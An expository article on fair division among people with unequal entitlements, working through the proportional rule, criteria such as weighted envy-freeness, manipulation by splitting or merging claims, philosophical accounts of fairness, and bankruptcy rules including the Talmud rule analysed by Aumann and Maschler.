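# Dividing money or time among people with unequal entitlements: the proportional rule and when it stops being fair

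## The problem: an amount to divide and people entitled to different parts of it

Fair division is the study of how to split something among several people so that each gets what they are due. Its modern form dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus introduced the requirement that each of n people get a piece they value at 1/n of the whole or more. *Fair and Square* (2015), a paper on dividing land, describes this as the most basic requirement of fairness. It suits people with equal rights, but heirs, business partners and creditors often have unequal rights to the money or time they have to divide.

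Suppose an aunt leaves €120,000, and her will gives Anna one half of it, Ben one third and Clara one sixth. E is the amount to divide, here €120,000. An entitlement is what a person has a right to in the division. A weight, written w_i, is person i's entitlement as a fraction of the whole, so Anna's weight is 1/2, Ben's is 1/3 and Clara's is 1/6. Weights always add up to 1. The share x_i is what person i ends up with. Shares cannot be negative, and they add up to E if nothing is left over.

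Most people would immediately choose the proportional rule, which gives each person i the fraction w_i of E. Whether that is fair depends partly on what the money is worth to each of the three people. The value function v_i(x) is how much the amount x is worth to person i, with v_i(0) = 0.

### Homogeneous and divisible goods

Feige and Tennenholtz (2014), in *On fair division of a homogeneous good*, call a good homogeneous if any two parts of the same size have the same value. Money in one account is homogeneous, because Anna has no reason to prefer one €10,000 portion of it to another.

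*On the fair division of a heterogeneous commodity* (Berliant, Thomson and Dunz, 1992) gives land as an example of a good that people can divide but whose parts differ. One hectare borders the river and another borders the road, and people may disagree about which is better. Such goods are usually pictured as a cake with different toppings, shared among children with different tastes. Disagreement makes them easier to share. If one heir wants the river and another wants the road, each can get more than half of the land's value by their own estimate. This is impossible with money, since an extra euro for one person is a euro less for someone else. However, *Beyond Cake Cutting* (2022) argues that the cake model makes many problems look harder than they are, because in many applications the cake consists of several separate homogeneous goods, and people care only about how much of each they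 get.

A good is divisible when people can cut it into portions of any size, which they cannot do with a house. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021) describe the simplest problem with indivisible goods in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*. If two people have equal entitlements to a single indivisible item, one of them must get nothing, so no rule can promise both of them even a small fraction of their half.

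The law often deals with this by having the thing sold and the money divided. Under the German Civil Code (LawEuro's English version, *Title 17. Co-ownership*), co-owners who end their co-ownership divide the object itself only if it can be split into identical parts that match their shares, without losing value. They then draw lots for the parts. Otherwise they sell it, by compulsory auction if it is a plot of land, and divide the proceeds. The *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* is a little less strict. If the co-owners cannot agree, the court orders a physical division unless that would substantially reduce the value, and cash payments can even out unequal parts. Heirs to a house therefore often end up dividing a sum of money, which is one reason the rules for dividing money matter for other kinds of property too.

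Money is not perfectly divisible either. If three people with equal rights to €100 get €33.33 each, one cent is left over, which is too little to be worth a lawsuit.

Euros are homogeneous only if they arrive at the same time and with the same certainty. At an interest rate of 3 per cent a year, €40,000 that Ben receives in ten years is worth about €29,800 today, so giving him the right number of euros ten years late does not give him his share. The heirs can correct for this by converting every payment into its value today before they divide. This works if all of them can borrow and save at roughly the same rate, but it works badly for somebody who has to pay the rent this month and cannot borrow.

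Time is homogeneous less often than money. *Cutting a Pie Is Not a Piece of Cake*, by Barbanel, Brams and Stromquist, mentions the "on call" periods of a daily cycle as something to cut up like a pie, and an hour on call at 3 a.m. is not the same as one at noon. *Fair Division of Time*, by Hosseini, Igarashi and Searns (2020), treats medical shifts and time slots at several facilities as layers of a cake, although nobody can use two facilities at once. Computer time can be homogeneous. In one of Feige and Tennenholtz's examples, several people each have a job to run on the same server before a common deadline. As long as the job finishes in time, its owner cares only about how many minutes it gets.

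In a middle case, all the doctors on a ward agree that an hour at night is as burdensome as two hours by day. They can then count every night hour double and divide the total as a homogeneous burden. If one of them likes working at night, they no longer share an exchange rate, and the problem is again one of cake-cutting.

### Where unequal entitlements come from

In "Fair Distribution", a chapter of his textbook *Fair Division and Collective Welfare*, the economist Hervé Moulin starts from Aristotle's maxim that we should treat equals equally, and unequals unequally, in proportion to the relevant similarities and differences. He warns against taking "proportion" too literally. The hard part is deciding which similarities and differences are relevant, and he names four principles for doing so. More than one can apply to the same case, and they often conflict.

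Moulin illustrates the four principles with a story that goes back to Plato, in which somebody must give a flute to one of four children. The first child has far fewer toys than the rest and should get it by the principle of compensation, which gives more to people whom circumstances outside their control have left worse off. The second worked hard at cleaning and mending the flute and should get it as a reward. The third is the child of the man who owns it. Moulin calls this claim an exogenous right because it doesn't depend on who needs the flute, who earned it or who would use it well. The fourth is a flutist and should get it by the principle of fitness, which favors the person who will make the best use of it, here because all four children will enjoy the music.

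A flute can't be cut up, but the children can divide the time they spend with it, and Moulin remarks that compensation would sometimes mean taking turns. Suppose every child gets 4 units of pleasure from hearing the flutist play and 2 from hearing any of the others, and whoever plays gets 8 more. If the flutist keeps the flute, she has 12 units and the others have 4 each, for a total of 24. If the four take equal turns, each gets an average of 2.5 from the music and 2 from playing, for a total of 18. The flutist loses 7.5 units and the others gain 0.5 each. If fitness means the largest total, it favours leaving the flute with her, while compensation favours taking turns.

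The principles also lead to different divisions when the good is divisible, as in Moulin's example of food in a besieged town. Compensation gives more to the sick and to children, reward to those who risked their lives to bring the food in, and fitness to the defenders. Exogenous rights lead either to equal rations or to rations based on social rank, because such rights can be equal, like the vote, or unequal, like shareholders' voting power.

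Weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 could come from any of the four:

- Anna, Ben and Clara may have put €30,000, €20,000 and €10,000 into a business, and the weights reward what they put in. Babaioff and colleagues also give partners with unequal investments as a case of unequal entitlement.
- They may inherit. *Weighted Envy-Freeness Revisited* (2025) calls inheritance a classic illustration, since closer relatives typically have a greater claim than distant ones.
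- They may stand for households of three, two and one. The same paper suggests the number of members as a family's weight when the thing to hand out is housing, which is compensation for a larger need.
- A research funder might expect half of the useful results to come from Anna's laboratory, and weight her by fitness.

Moulin doubts that reward often yields exact numbers, though it looks the most solid of these grounds. A person's right to what her labour produces settles a division only when her product can be told apart from everyone else's. People who fish in the same lake cannot separate their products this way, because each one's catch depends on what the others take. When the grounds for an unequal split are in doubt, German law assumes that co-owners have equal shares.

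From here on, we assume the entitlements are settled before the division starts. The aunt's will is valid, and we don't ask whether Clara deserved more than a sixth. People tend to confuse whether the weights are right with whether a split respects them. An unjust will remains unjust even if the split follows its weights to the cent. Fixing the weights first also helps avoid counting the same thing twice. If the aunt gave Clara only a sixth because Clara is rich, Clara's wealth is a poor reason to cut her share again.

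### Fractions of the whole and sums owed

Instead of leaving Anna "half of my estate", the aunt could have left €90,000 to Anna, €60,000 to Ben and €30,000 to Clara. An entitlement stated as a fixed amount is called a claim, written c_i. The three claims add up to €180,000, but the account holds only €120,000.

Claims can add up to more or less than the estate, whereas weights add up to 1 whatever its size. Moulin gives examples of both cases. A pharmacist may have less insulin in stock than the prescriptions call for, and a bankrupt firm owes its creditors more than its assets will bring. A pianist who used to earn $50,000 a year and a violinist who used to earn $100,000 form a duo that brings in $210,000 in its first year. If their old salaries are their claims, $60,000 is left over that neither has a claim to.

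The two forms also give different results when the amount changes. Suppose a forgotten second account brings the aunt's estate to €240,000. Under the will with fractions, Anna is entitled to half of the new money as well. Under the will with sums, she is still owed €90,000, Ben and Clara are still owed their original sums, and the will doesn't cover the remaining €60,000.

Dividing each claim by the total of all claims turns any set of claims into weights. Here that gives Anna 90,000/180,000 = 1/2 and the others 1/3 and 1/6, which are the weights in the original will. But the weights don't show how large the claims are. Claims of €9,000, €6,000 and €3,000 give the same weights, although €120,000 would cover them more than six times over.

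### What an amount is worth

A value function can measure different things. Moulin mentions the pleasure a child takes in a piece of cake of a given size, and a patient's chance of recovery after a given quantity of a drug. For money, it might measure what a person can do with a given amount.

Value is linear when each extra unit is worth the same as the one before. If Anna has a large loan at 5 per cent and uses everything she gets to pay it down, each €10,000 saves her €500 of interest a year.

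Value is concave when each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and convex when it is worth more. Moulin's case for the concave shape is the cake, of which the first bite is the best. Drugs are one of his cases against assuming it everywhere, since one antibiotic pill does no good and twenty may cure. The square root and the square are convenient examples of the two shapes. With x in tens of thousands of euros:

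| Amount received | Linear: v(x) = x | Concave: v(x) = √x | Convex: v(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| €20,000 | 2 | 1.41 | 4 |
| €30,000 | 3 | 1.73 | 9 |
| €40,000 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

In the concave column the second €10,000 adds 0.41 and the fourth only 0.27. In the convex column they add 3 and 7.

Feige and Tennenholtz define a function v as concave if, for any two amounts x and y and any number λ between 0 and 1, v(λx + (1 − λ)y) is at least λv(x) + (1 − λ)v(y), and convex if it is at most that. The definition compares the value of an amount in between with the weighted average of the values at the two ends. With λ = 1/2 and the amounts zero and €40,000, the amount in between is €20,000. The concave function gives 1.41 for that amount, against an average of 1 for the two ends, and the convex function gives 4, against an average of 8. A linear function makes the two sides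 equal, so it is both concave and convex.

The units of a value function are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ben's values by ten does not change his preferences, so we can't compare a value of 14 for Ben with a value of 4 for Anna until somebody puts the two on a common scale. Feige and Tennenholtz choose such a scale and concede that any choice is arbitrary to some extent.

Value functions also don't always keep rising as the amount grows. Feige and Tennenholtz mention a researcher who receives a larger grant than she asked for and gains only paperwork, because she cannot spend the excess within the rules. *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* (Aziz, He and colleagues, 2026) excludes that case by assuming that more is never worse, but allows any other shape. One of its examples is a community group that wants to hold a dinner in a shared hall. Less than half the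 hall is useless to the group, three quarters is no better than half, and the whole hall is better than either because the group can then use the full music system.

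## Calculating the proportional split, and why it is the usual answer

The formula for the proportional rule is

x_i = w_i E

Of the aunt's €120,000, Anna gets 1/2 × €120,000 = €60,000, Ben gets 1/3 × €120,000 = €40,000 and Clara gets 1/6 × €120,000 = €20,000. Nothing is left over, because the weights add up to 1.

If the will names sums of money, everybody gets the same fraction of their claim. The €120,000 covers two thirds of the €180,000 that the aunt promised in her second will, and two thirds of each claim again comes to €60,000, €40,000 and €20,000.

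The formula works for time as well. Suppose the three heirs also own a server together, with the same weights, and can use it for 120 minutes tonight. Anna gets 60 minutes, Ben 40 and Clara 20. This calculation is enough if they care only about how many minutes they get before morning.

The heirs can also do the sums in almost any order. If the bank releases €90,000 now and €30,000 next year, Anna gets €45,000 and then €15,000, still €60,000 in total. If Clara takes her €20,000 and leaves, and Anna and Ben divide the other €100,000 in the ratio 3 to 2, they still get €60,000 and €40,000. In *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014), a survey of rules for dividing too little money among claimants, Thomson calls this second property consistency. He also notes that the proportional rule is "self-dual", meaning that dividing the money or the shortfall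 gives the same result. The claims exceed the estate by €60,000. Dividing that loss in proportion to the claims costs Anna €30,000, Ben €20,000 and Clara €10,000, and leaves them with the same shares. These properties make the proportional rule convenient, but they don't prove it right, since other rules have some of them too.

### Leftover cents and minutes

Payments have to be in whole cents. If the three heirs divide €100.01, their exact shares are €50.005, about €33.3367 and about €16.6683. Rounding every share down leaves two cents over. A common solution is to give the leftover cents to those who lost the most from rounding, here Clara (0.83 of a cent) and Ben (0.67). The shares are then €50.00, €33.34 and €16.67.

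Rounding matters more if the server runs only in ten-minute slots. The 100 minutes make ten slots, and the exact shares are 5, 3⅓ and 1⅔. Anna first gets five slots, Ben three and Clara one, which leaves one slot over. Clara is two thirds of a slot short and Ben is one third short, so by the same method the last slot goes to Clara.

Ben may object that he then loses out every time. If the three share the server only once, they can draw lots for the spare slot, giving Clara two chances in three and Ben one in three. On average Ben then gets 3⅓ slots and Clara 1⅔, so the division is proportional ex ante, meaning before the draw. If they share the server every week, Clara can take the spare slot in two weeks out of three and Ben in the other, without a lottery. After three weeks Anna has had 15 of the thirty slots, Ben 10 and Clara 5.

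### Three criteria for a fair split

To judge whether a split respects the weights, we need to compare what the shares are worth to the people who get them. There are several ways to do this.

Weighted proportionality compares a person's share with the whole. Each person should receive at least the fraction w_i of the value that he or she puts on the whole:

v_i(x_i) ≥ w_i v_i(E)

*Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (Babaioff and Feige, 2024) calls the right-hand side the person's proportional share. With equal weights, this share is 1/n of the value of the whole, which is Steinhaus's original requirement.

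Weighted envy-freeness compares a person's share with everybody else's. For people with equal rights, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Fair Division*, define envy-freeness as each liking their own bundle at least as much as anyone else's. That doesn't suit unequal rights, since Ben would obviously rather have Anna's €60,000 than his own €40,000, and he has no right to it. He should therefore compare value per unit of weight. For all persons i and j:

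v_i(x_i)/w_i ≥ v_i(x_j)/w_j

Both sides use person i's own value function. Ben judges Anna's share by what it would be worth to him.

Weighted equitability requires that the value each person places on their own share, divided by their weight, be the same for everyone, so v_i(x_i)/w_i = v_j(x_j)/w_j for all i and j.

Suppose that value is linear, so v_i(x) = a_i x, where a_i > 0 is the value of one euro to person i. Weighted proportionality then requires a_i x_i ≥ w_i a_i E. Dividing by a_i gives x_i ≥ w_i E, so nobody gets less than the proportional share. If anybody got more, the shares would add up to more than E, which is impossible. Hence x_i = w_i E for everybody.

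Under weighted envy-freeness, a_i x_i/w_i ≥ a_i x_j/w_j. The a_i cancels again, leaving x_i/w_i ≥ x_j/w_j. The same holds with i and j swapped, so the two ratios are equal. Everybody therefore gets the same amount k per unit of weight, and x_i = k w_i. If the heirs hand out everything, the shares add up to E and the weights to 1, so k = E and the split is proportional. The proof doesn't work if they hold some money back. For example, shares of €30,000, €20,000 and €10,000, with €60,000 left in the bank, are free of weighted envy but not weighted proportional.

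Weighted equitability is different because it compares two people's value functions. It requires a_i x_i/w_i to equal the same k for everyone, so x_i = k w_i/a_i, and the a_i doesn't cancel. Suppose all three heirs will use the money to pay off large loans, and value it by the interest they save each year. Anna's bank charges 5 per cent, and Ben's and Clara's charge 10 per cent.

| Heir | Interest rate | Proportional share | Interest saved ÷ weight | Equitable share | Interest saved ÷ weight |
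|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | €60,000 | €6,000 | €80,000 | €8,000 |
| Ben | 10% | €40,000 | €12,000 | €26,667 | €8,000 |
| Clara | 10% | €20,000 | €12,000 | €13,333 | €8,000 |

Measured this way, an equitable split moves €20,000 from Ben and Clara to Anna because she has the cheaper loan, and few people would think she has a right to the money.

The result changes if each person measures value as a fraction of what the whole €120,000 would be worth to them. For Anna, the whole would save €6,000 a year and €60,000 saves €3,000, so her share is worth one half. In general a_i E = 1, so every a_i is 1/E, and x_i = k w_i/a_i becomes proportional to w_i again. Equitability therefore supports the proportional split only on this scale. One can defend the scale because it stops people's interest rates, or their general enthusiasm for money, from affecting their shares, but that is close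 to assuming what we wanted to show. Weighted proportionality and weighted envy-freeness avoid this problem because neither requires comparing one person's values with another's.

When value is linear, only one division of money satisfies weighted proportionality, whereas many divisions of a cake can. The proofs depend on this linearity. Once each extra euro is worth less than the one before, the three criteria no longer lead to the same split.

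### Treating one person as several

Another argument for the proportional rule uses equal division instead of value functions. The weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 equal 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Imagine replacing the heirs with six people, each entitled to 1/6: three copies of Anna, two of Ben, and Clara. Six people with equal entitlements to €120,000 should get €20,000 each. Anna collects her three copies' shares, €60,000, Ben collects €40,000, and Clara gets €20,000.

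The same method works for all weights that are ratios of whole numbers. If one shareholder owns 8/13 of a company and another owns 5/13, thirteen copies are enough. If a weight is something like 1/√2, no number of copies matches it exactly, but we can get as close as we like by using more copies.

The argument has two premises. The first is that people with equal entitlements should get equal amounts, which hardly anybody disputes for money. The second is that a person with 3/6 should get as much as three people with 1/6 each would get together. Three people with €20,000 each might well benefit more in total than Anna does with €60,000, so someone who cares about total benefit could reject the second premise and want to give Anna less than three times what Clara gets.

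This objection doesn't apply if the will leaves Anna half of the estate, because half of the estate is €60,000. It is stronger when the weights come from something other than money. If Anna worked three days a week on a project and Clara worked one, somebody has to decide how much more Anna should get for working three times as many days. The copies argument settles this only if Anna's three days count for as much as one day each from three people.

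### Splitting and merging

There is a good reason to accept the second premise, which has to do with how easily people can change the list of names.

Babaioff and Feige mention inheritance over several generations, in which grandchildren have smaller entitlements than their aunts and uncles. If Ben had died before the aunt and his two children split his third equally, the proportional rule would give each child €20,000 and still give Anna €60,000 and Clara €20,000. Equal division per head, which ignores the weights, would give each person €30,000 instead of the €40,000 each would get with three heirs. Ben's side of the family would then get €60,000 instead of €40,000, and Clara would lose €10,000 only because Ben had two children instead of one.

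People can also do this on purpose. If Ben is alive and Anna signs over a sixth of the estate to each of her two daughters, there are five heirs, and equal division gives each €24,000. Anna's family gets €72,000, compared with €40,000 if she had kept her entitlement whole, which gives Ben a reason to divide his entitlement among his relatives too.

Other rules reward people for joining together. Suppose a rule divides the money in proportion to the squares of the weights, which are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/36. Anna gets €77,143, Ben €34,286 and Clara €8,571. If Ben and Clara pool their entitlements, they hold 1/2, the same as Anna, and together get €60,000 instead of €42,857.

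de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, calls a rule non-manipulable if nobody can ever gain in either of these ways. The paper's examples come from business. A husband and wife can present themselves to a bankrupt firm as one creditor, the partners of a firm can appear as separate creditors, and a bank can transfer parts of its claim to its subsidiaries. The proportional rule is non-manipulable, because w_i E stays the same when people cut w_i into pieces and add the pieces up again. It is also the only such rule. The proof, written here for weights, goes as follows.

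1. Ben's share depends only on his own weight. Let everybody except Ben pool their entitlements under one name. This can't change what they get in total, since otherwise they would gain either by pooling or by splitting up again. So it can't change what remains for Ben. He gets the same whether one person or fifty people hold the other two thirds.
2. It doesn't depend on his name either. Suppose Ben and Clara have a weight of w/2 each, and Anna holds the rest. If they pool under Ben's name, they get what the rule gives Ben for a weight of w. If they pool under Clara's name, they get what it gives Clara for w. Both amounts must equal what the two had before pooling, so they equal each other. One function f(w) therefore describes everybody's share.
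3. The function f is additive, meaning that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). A person with weight a + b can split it into a and b, and must neither gain nor lose.
4. If n people have a weight of 1/n each, they all get the same and together they get E, so f(1/n) = E/n. By additivity, f(m/n) = mE/n, which is the copies argument again. For other weights we use the fact that no share is negative. Then f(a + b) is never less than f(a), so a larger weight never gets less. Take a weight of 1/√2, about 0.7071, which lies between 724/1024 and 725/1024. Its share of €120,000 must lie between €84,843.75 and €84,960.94. Finer fractions narrow this down to exactly E/√2, and the same works for every weight. Hence f(w) = wE.

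Economists reached this result in stages. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill 1980, published in a journal in 1982) started the mathematical study of conflicting claims. O'Neill showed that the proportional rule is the only one that is proof against splitting and merging and also meets three further conditions: equal claims get equal shares, small changes in the claims don't cause jumps in the shares (at least at one point), and adding a person with a claim of zero doesn't change the others' shares. Chun (1988), in *The proportional solution for rights problems*, showed that the zero-claim condition was unnecessary. De Frutos then showed that the other two were also unnecessary, leaving only the assumptions that the rule is proof against splitting and merging and that no share is negative.

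That requirement is needed because some additive functions aren't proportional. They take very large positive and negative values within every interval, so a rule built on one would give some heirs huge fortunes and others huge debts for almost identical weights. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) shows that a much weaker condition excludes them, namely that some person's share has an upper or lower limit over some small range of claims. It also shows that we only need to consider splits into two and mergers of two. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja et al., 2022) shows that if all claims are positive rational numbers, it is enough that nobody gains when identical claimants merge or when somebody splits into identical claimants. This is almost the same as the copies argument, except that the copies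 are real people.

Ju and colleagues also study a milder test, in which people can move parts of their entitlements among themselves but can't add or remove names. Equal division passes this test. If Anna gives some of her weight to Clara, there are still three heirs and each still gets €40,000. A mixture also passes. If the heirs divide half of the money equally and half in proportion to the weights, they get €50,000, €40,000 and €30,000, and no transfer of weights within a pair changes the pair's total. To exclude these rules we have to require that somebody with a weight of zero gets nothing. Equal division fails this condition, since a stranger added to the list with no entitlement would get as much as Anna. Ju and colleagues prove that the splitting and merging test is equivalent to the milder test together with this condition and O'Neill's condition about zero claims.

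The same mathematics applies to probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives sunshine a probability of 0.3, clouds 0.2, rain 0.1 and snow 0.4, and then learns that it won't snow. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities, the forecaster scales up the other three by the same factor until they add up to 1, which gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Ju and colleagues obtain Bayes' rule from the same theorem, with types of weather in place of people and a total probability of 1 in place of the money. Splitting has a natural meaning here too, since the chance of rain shouldn't go up just because the forecaster lists light rain and heavy rain separately.

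Rounding leaves a small loophole. Ju and colleagues note that no rule can pass their tests if all shares have to be whole numbers. In the example with ten slots on the server, Ben was due 3⅓ slots and got three. Suppose he puts half of his entitlement in his sister's name. Ben, his sister and Clara are now each due 1⅔ slots. After everybody has taken their whole slots, two are left for these three people, so at least one goes to Ben or his sister. Together they get three or four slots, so Ben can't lose by splitting his entitlement and may gain a slot.

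This argument has limits as a case about fairness. De Frutos concedes that the test is too demanding where people can't manipulate the result by merging or splitting their claims. In income tax, for example, a married couple may be able to file jointly, but a single taxpayer can't split into two. Where people can only merge, or only split, other rules also pass the test. A probate court also knows who the heirs are, and it can refuse to recognise a transfer made only to get more money.

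But Ben's children did not scheme against anyone, and Clara would still have reason to complain about losing €10,000 to them. Company shares, debts and investments can all change hands, and it seems arbitrary for the number of people who hold a claim to affect what the other owners get. The argument is much weaker when people are entitled to something simply because they are people. In a besieged town, a family that grows from three to five needs more food, and it is right for a rule to give it more.

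### Aristotle and Broome on proportion

Thomson credits the proportional rule to Aristotle, who discusses just distribution in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. For Aristotle, a distribution is just when the ratio between two people's shares equals the ratio between their worth. Anna's and Ben's entitlements are in the ratio 3 to 2, and so are their shares of €60,000 and €40,000. Aristotle contrasts this with correcting a wrong, where a judge takes back what one person gained at the other's expense, regardless of who is worthier. He adds that people agree that shares should follow worth but disagree about what worth is. Democrats equate it with free birth, oligarchs with wealth, and others with virtue.

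The maxim that unequals should get unequal shares is a weaker requirement than the equality of ratios. Shares of €70,000, €35,000 and €15,000 would also treat the three heirs unequally and in the right order. The copies argument and the splitting argument are two ways to justify the exact ratio as well as the order.

The philosopher John Broome gave a modern account in his article "Fairness" (1990). He uses the word "claim" more broadly than we have so far, for any duty to provide a good that we owe to the person herself. If a surgeon would use a grant to save lives, that is a reason to give it to her, but not a claim, because we don't owe it to her. When ordinary reasons conflict, the stronger side wins and the weaker side gets nothing. Broome thinks fairness instead requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so a weaker claim should still get something. He does not mean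 "proportion" too precisely, so his view supports the exact formula less than it might seem to. His main concern is that equal claims are satisfied equally, stronger claims get more, and weaker ones are not ignored.

Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, use two examples to distinguish the size of a claim from its strength. In the first, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. The debts are equally strong because Romeo promised to repay both, so each creditor should get half of what he is owed, or 10 and 30. In the second, two partners spent one day and three days a week, respectively, on a project that is now worth 20. Both have a claim to the full 20, but the second partner's claim is three times as strong, so they should get 5 and 15. In our terms, the debts are claims c_i, and the strengths of the partners' claims, scaled to add up to 1,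 are weights w_i.

Wintein and Heilmann object that, by Broome's formula, Romeo can be perfectly fair while keeping some or all of the money. If he pays 5 to Abram and 15 to Benvolio and keeps the other 20, Benvolio still gets three times as much as Abram, and both get a quarter of what he owes them. The formula makes this just as fair as paying them 10 and 30, or paying them nothing. Broome accepts this. In a passage that Piller quotes in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome writes that fairness can be "perfectly achieved" even if all the candidates get nothing. That is hard to believe when a debtor has money and keeps it.

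Piller replies on Broome's behalf that Romeo does something wrong but not unfair. On this view, the duty to satisfy claims belongs to morality in general. Fairness concerns only how one person's treatment compares with another's, and Romeo has not favoured either of his creditors. Other philosophers count the wrong as unfairness. Brad Hooker, whom Wintein and Heilmann quote, holds that fairness requires "the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims". He speaks of absolute fairness, which depends on whether a person gets what we owe her, whatever happens to the others. Wintein and Heilmann include both satisfying claims and comparative treatment in fairness, and give priority to satisfying claims when the two conflict.

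The disagreement is similar to the difference between two criteria for a fair split, weighted envy-freeness and weighted proportionality. If half of the aunt's money stays in the bank and the heirs get €30,000, €20,000 and €10,000, the split satisfies Broome's formula and gives no heir a reason for weighted envy. But each heir gets less than their weighted share of the whole sum, so the split fails weighted proportionality, which is closer to what Hooker has in mind.

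Both sides agree that Romeo should pay out all of the 40, with 10 going to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. They disagree about cases where the money can't be divided in proportion. Suppose Benvolio has disappeared and Romeo can't pay him anything. Romeo can either repay Abram's 20 in full or pay nobody. Paying nobody treats the two creditors equally, so Broome has to say that it is fairer, though he can add that Romeo should still repay Abram, because the duty to pay a debt matters more here than equal treatment. Wintein and Heilmann think repaying Abram is also the fair thing to do. Their view is closer to how most people would describe the case, but it doesn't refute Broome's account, since he doesn't claim that the fairest option is always the right one.

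## When the sums owed do not match the amount available

When entitlements are sums owed, their total, C, may differ from the amount available, E. If value is still linear, the heirs only have to settle how people with claims of different sizes should share a shortage or surplus.

Suppose the aunt promised €100 to Clara, €200 to Ben and €300 to Anna, the same proportions as in her second will, but left only €200. Thomson sets three conditions for dividing the money: nobody pays in, nobody gets more than their claim, and the shares add up to the amount available. Many rules meet these conditions, and *Historical claims problems* (2025) names four as the most prominent.

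### Four ways to share a shortage

The proportional rule pays the same fraction of every claim, so x_i = (E/C) c_i. Here E/C is 200/600, so each heir gets a third of what the aunt promised.

The constrained equal awards rule gives everybody the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. In symbols, x_i = min(c_i, λ), where λ is the number that makes the shares add up to E. The calculation starts by dividing the money equally. Anybody whose claim is below the equal share is paid in full, and the rest is divided equally among the others, until no remaining claim is below the equal share. Dividing €200 equally gives each heir €66.67, which is less than even Clara's claim, so those are the final shares. If the aunt had left €400, an equal share would be €133.33. Clara would get the €100 she claims, and Ben and Anna would get €150 each.

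The constrained equal losses rule makes everybody lose the same amount, except that nobody loses more than their claim. Each person gets x_i = max(c_i − μ, 0), where c_i is their claim and μ is the common loss. The heirs are €400 short, which is €133.33 each. Clara's claim is smaller than that, so she gets nothing. Ben and Anna then claim a total of €500 from the €200. They lose €150 each, so Ben gets €50 and Anna gets €150.

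The Talmud rule builds on a rule for two people. The Mishna, the text on which the Talmud comments, describes two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half of the garment to the first, and they split the other half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. This is the contested garment rule. With money, each person first gets whatever the other doesn't claim, which is max(E − c_j, 0), and they share the remainder equally. If Clara and Ben divided €150 with claims of €100 and €200, Clara would concede €50 and Ben would concede nothing. They would split the other €100 equally, so Clara would get €50 and Ben €100.

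For more than two people, the Talmud rule uses half-claims:

- If E is at most half of C, apply equal awards, but with half of each claim as the upper limit.
- If E is more than half of C, give everybody half of their claim, and apply equal losses to the other halves.

The heirs' half-claims of €50, €100 and €150 add up to €300, so the first case applies. An equal share would be €66.67, which is above Clara's limit of €50, so she gets €50 and Ben and Anna get €75 each.

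| Rule, with €200 to divide | Clara (claim €100) | Ben (claim €200) | Anna (claim €300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Constrained equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 |

Which rule seems fair depends on what the claims are for. Moulin finds equal losses appealing when a pharmacist runs short of insulin, assuming that going without a given number of units harms every patient equally. For sleeping pills or diet pills, where the claims don't rest on an objective need, he prefers equal awards, in effect giving everyone the same number of ration coupons. The assumption about insulin is plausible for a small shortage, but if there are only 200 units for prescriptions of 100, 200 and 300, equal losses leaves the patient prescribed 100 units with none.

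### The Talmud's figures and what Aumann and Maschler proved

The numbers in the last row of the table are about two thousand years old and come from the Mishna, which describes a man who died owing 100, 200 and 300 to three women he had married. If he left 100, each gets 33⅓. If he left 200, they get 50, 75 and 75. If he left 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. The first division is equal, the third is proportional, and the second seems to be neither. Many Talmudic authorities rejected the passage, others assumed special circumstances, and one modern scholar suspected a copying error.

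Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found a principle that fits all three cases. A division is consistent if any two creditors who pool their shares and divide the total by the contested garment rule end up with the same amounts as before. In the middle case, the first two women got 125 between them. The first concedes 25 to the second, who concedes nothing, and they split the remaining 100, which again gives 50 and 75. The last two got 150 between them, and since both claim more than that, they get 75 each. The other two cases are also consistent.

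Aumann and Maschler proved that every such problem has exactly one consistent division, and that the Talmud rule produces it. If there were two, one creditor would get more in the first and another would get more in the second. In whichever division gives this pair more in total, or in either if the totals are equal, one of them would get less than in the other division. That is impossible, because a consistent division splits each pair's total by the contested garment rule, which never gives either person less when the total is the same or larger.

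Aumann and Maschler also proved that this division is the nucleolus, a solution from cooperative game theory. Each group of creditors can guarantee itself a certain amount without going to court, by paying everybody else in full and keeping whatever is left. Measured against these guarantees, the nucleolus makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Aumann and Maschler noticed this match first and looked for the simpler explanation afterwards. They don't suppose that the rabbis knew game theory.

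Three examples can't determine a general rule, however. All three of the Mishna's estates are at most half of the total debt. Piniles, a nineteenth-century scholar, had proposed a rule that agrees with the Talmud rule up to that point and differs from it above. The evidence against his rule is the garment case, where it would give 5/8 and 3/8. So the case for Aumann and Maschler's reading depends on connecting two passages about different kinds of dispute. Most later codifiers of Jewish law, including Maimonides in the twelfth century, used equal awards for bankruptcy instead of the Talmud rule.

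Aumann and Maschler also try to explain why the rule changes halfway. A creditor who gets back less than half of her money has written the loan off and is glad of whatever she receives, so the creditors should share the awards equally. One who gets back more than half thinks about what is missing, so they should share the losses equally. The Talmud often treats more than half of a thing as the whole, as in the rules for kosher slaughter, and this supports their reading of the text. Their explanation is weaker as an argument about fairness, since it depends on a guess about how creditors feel.

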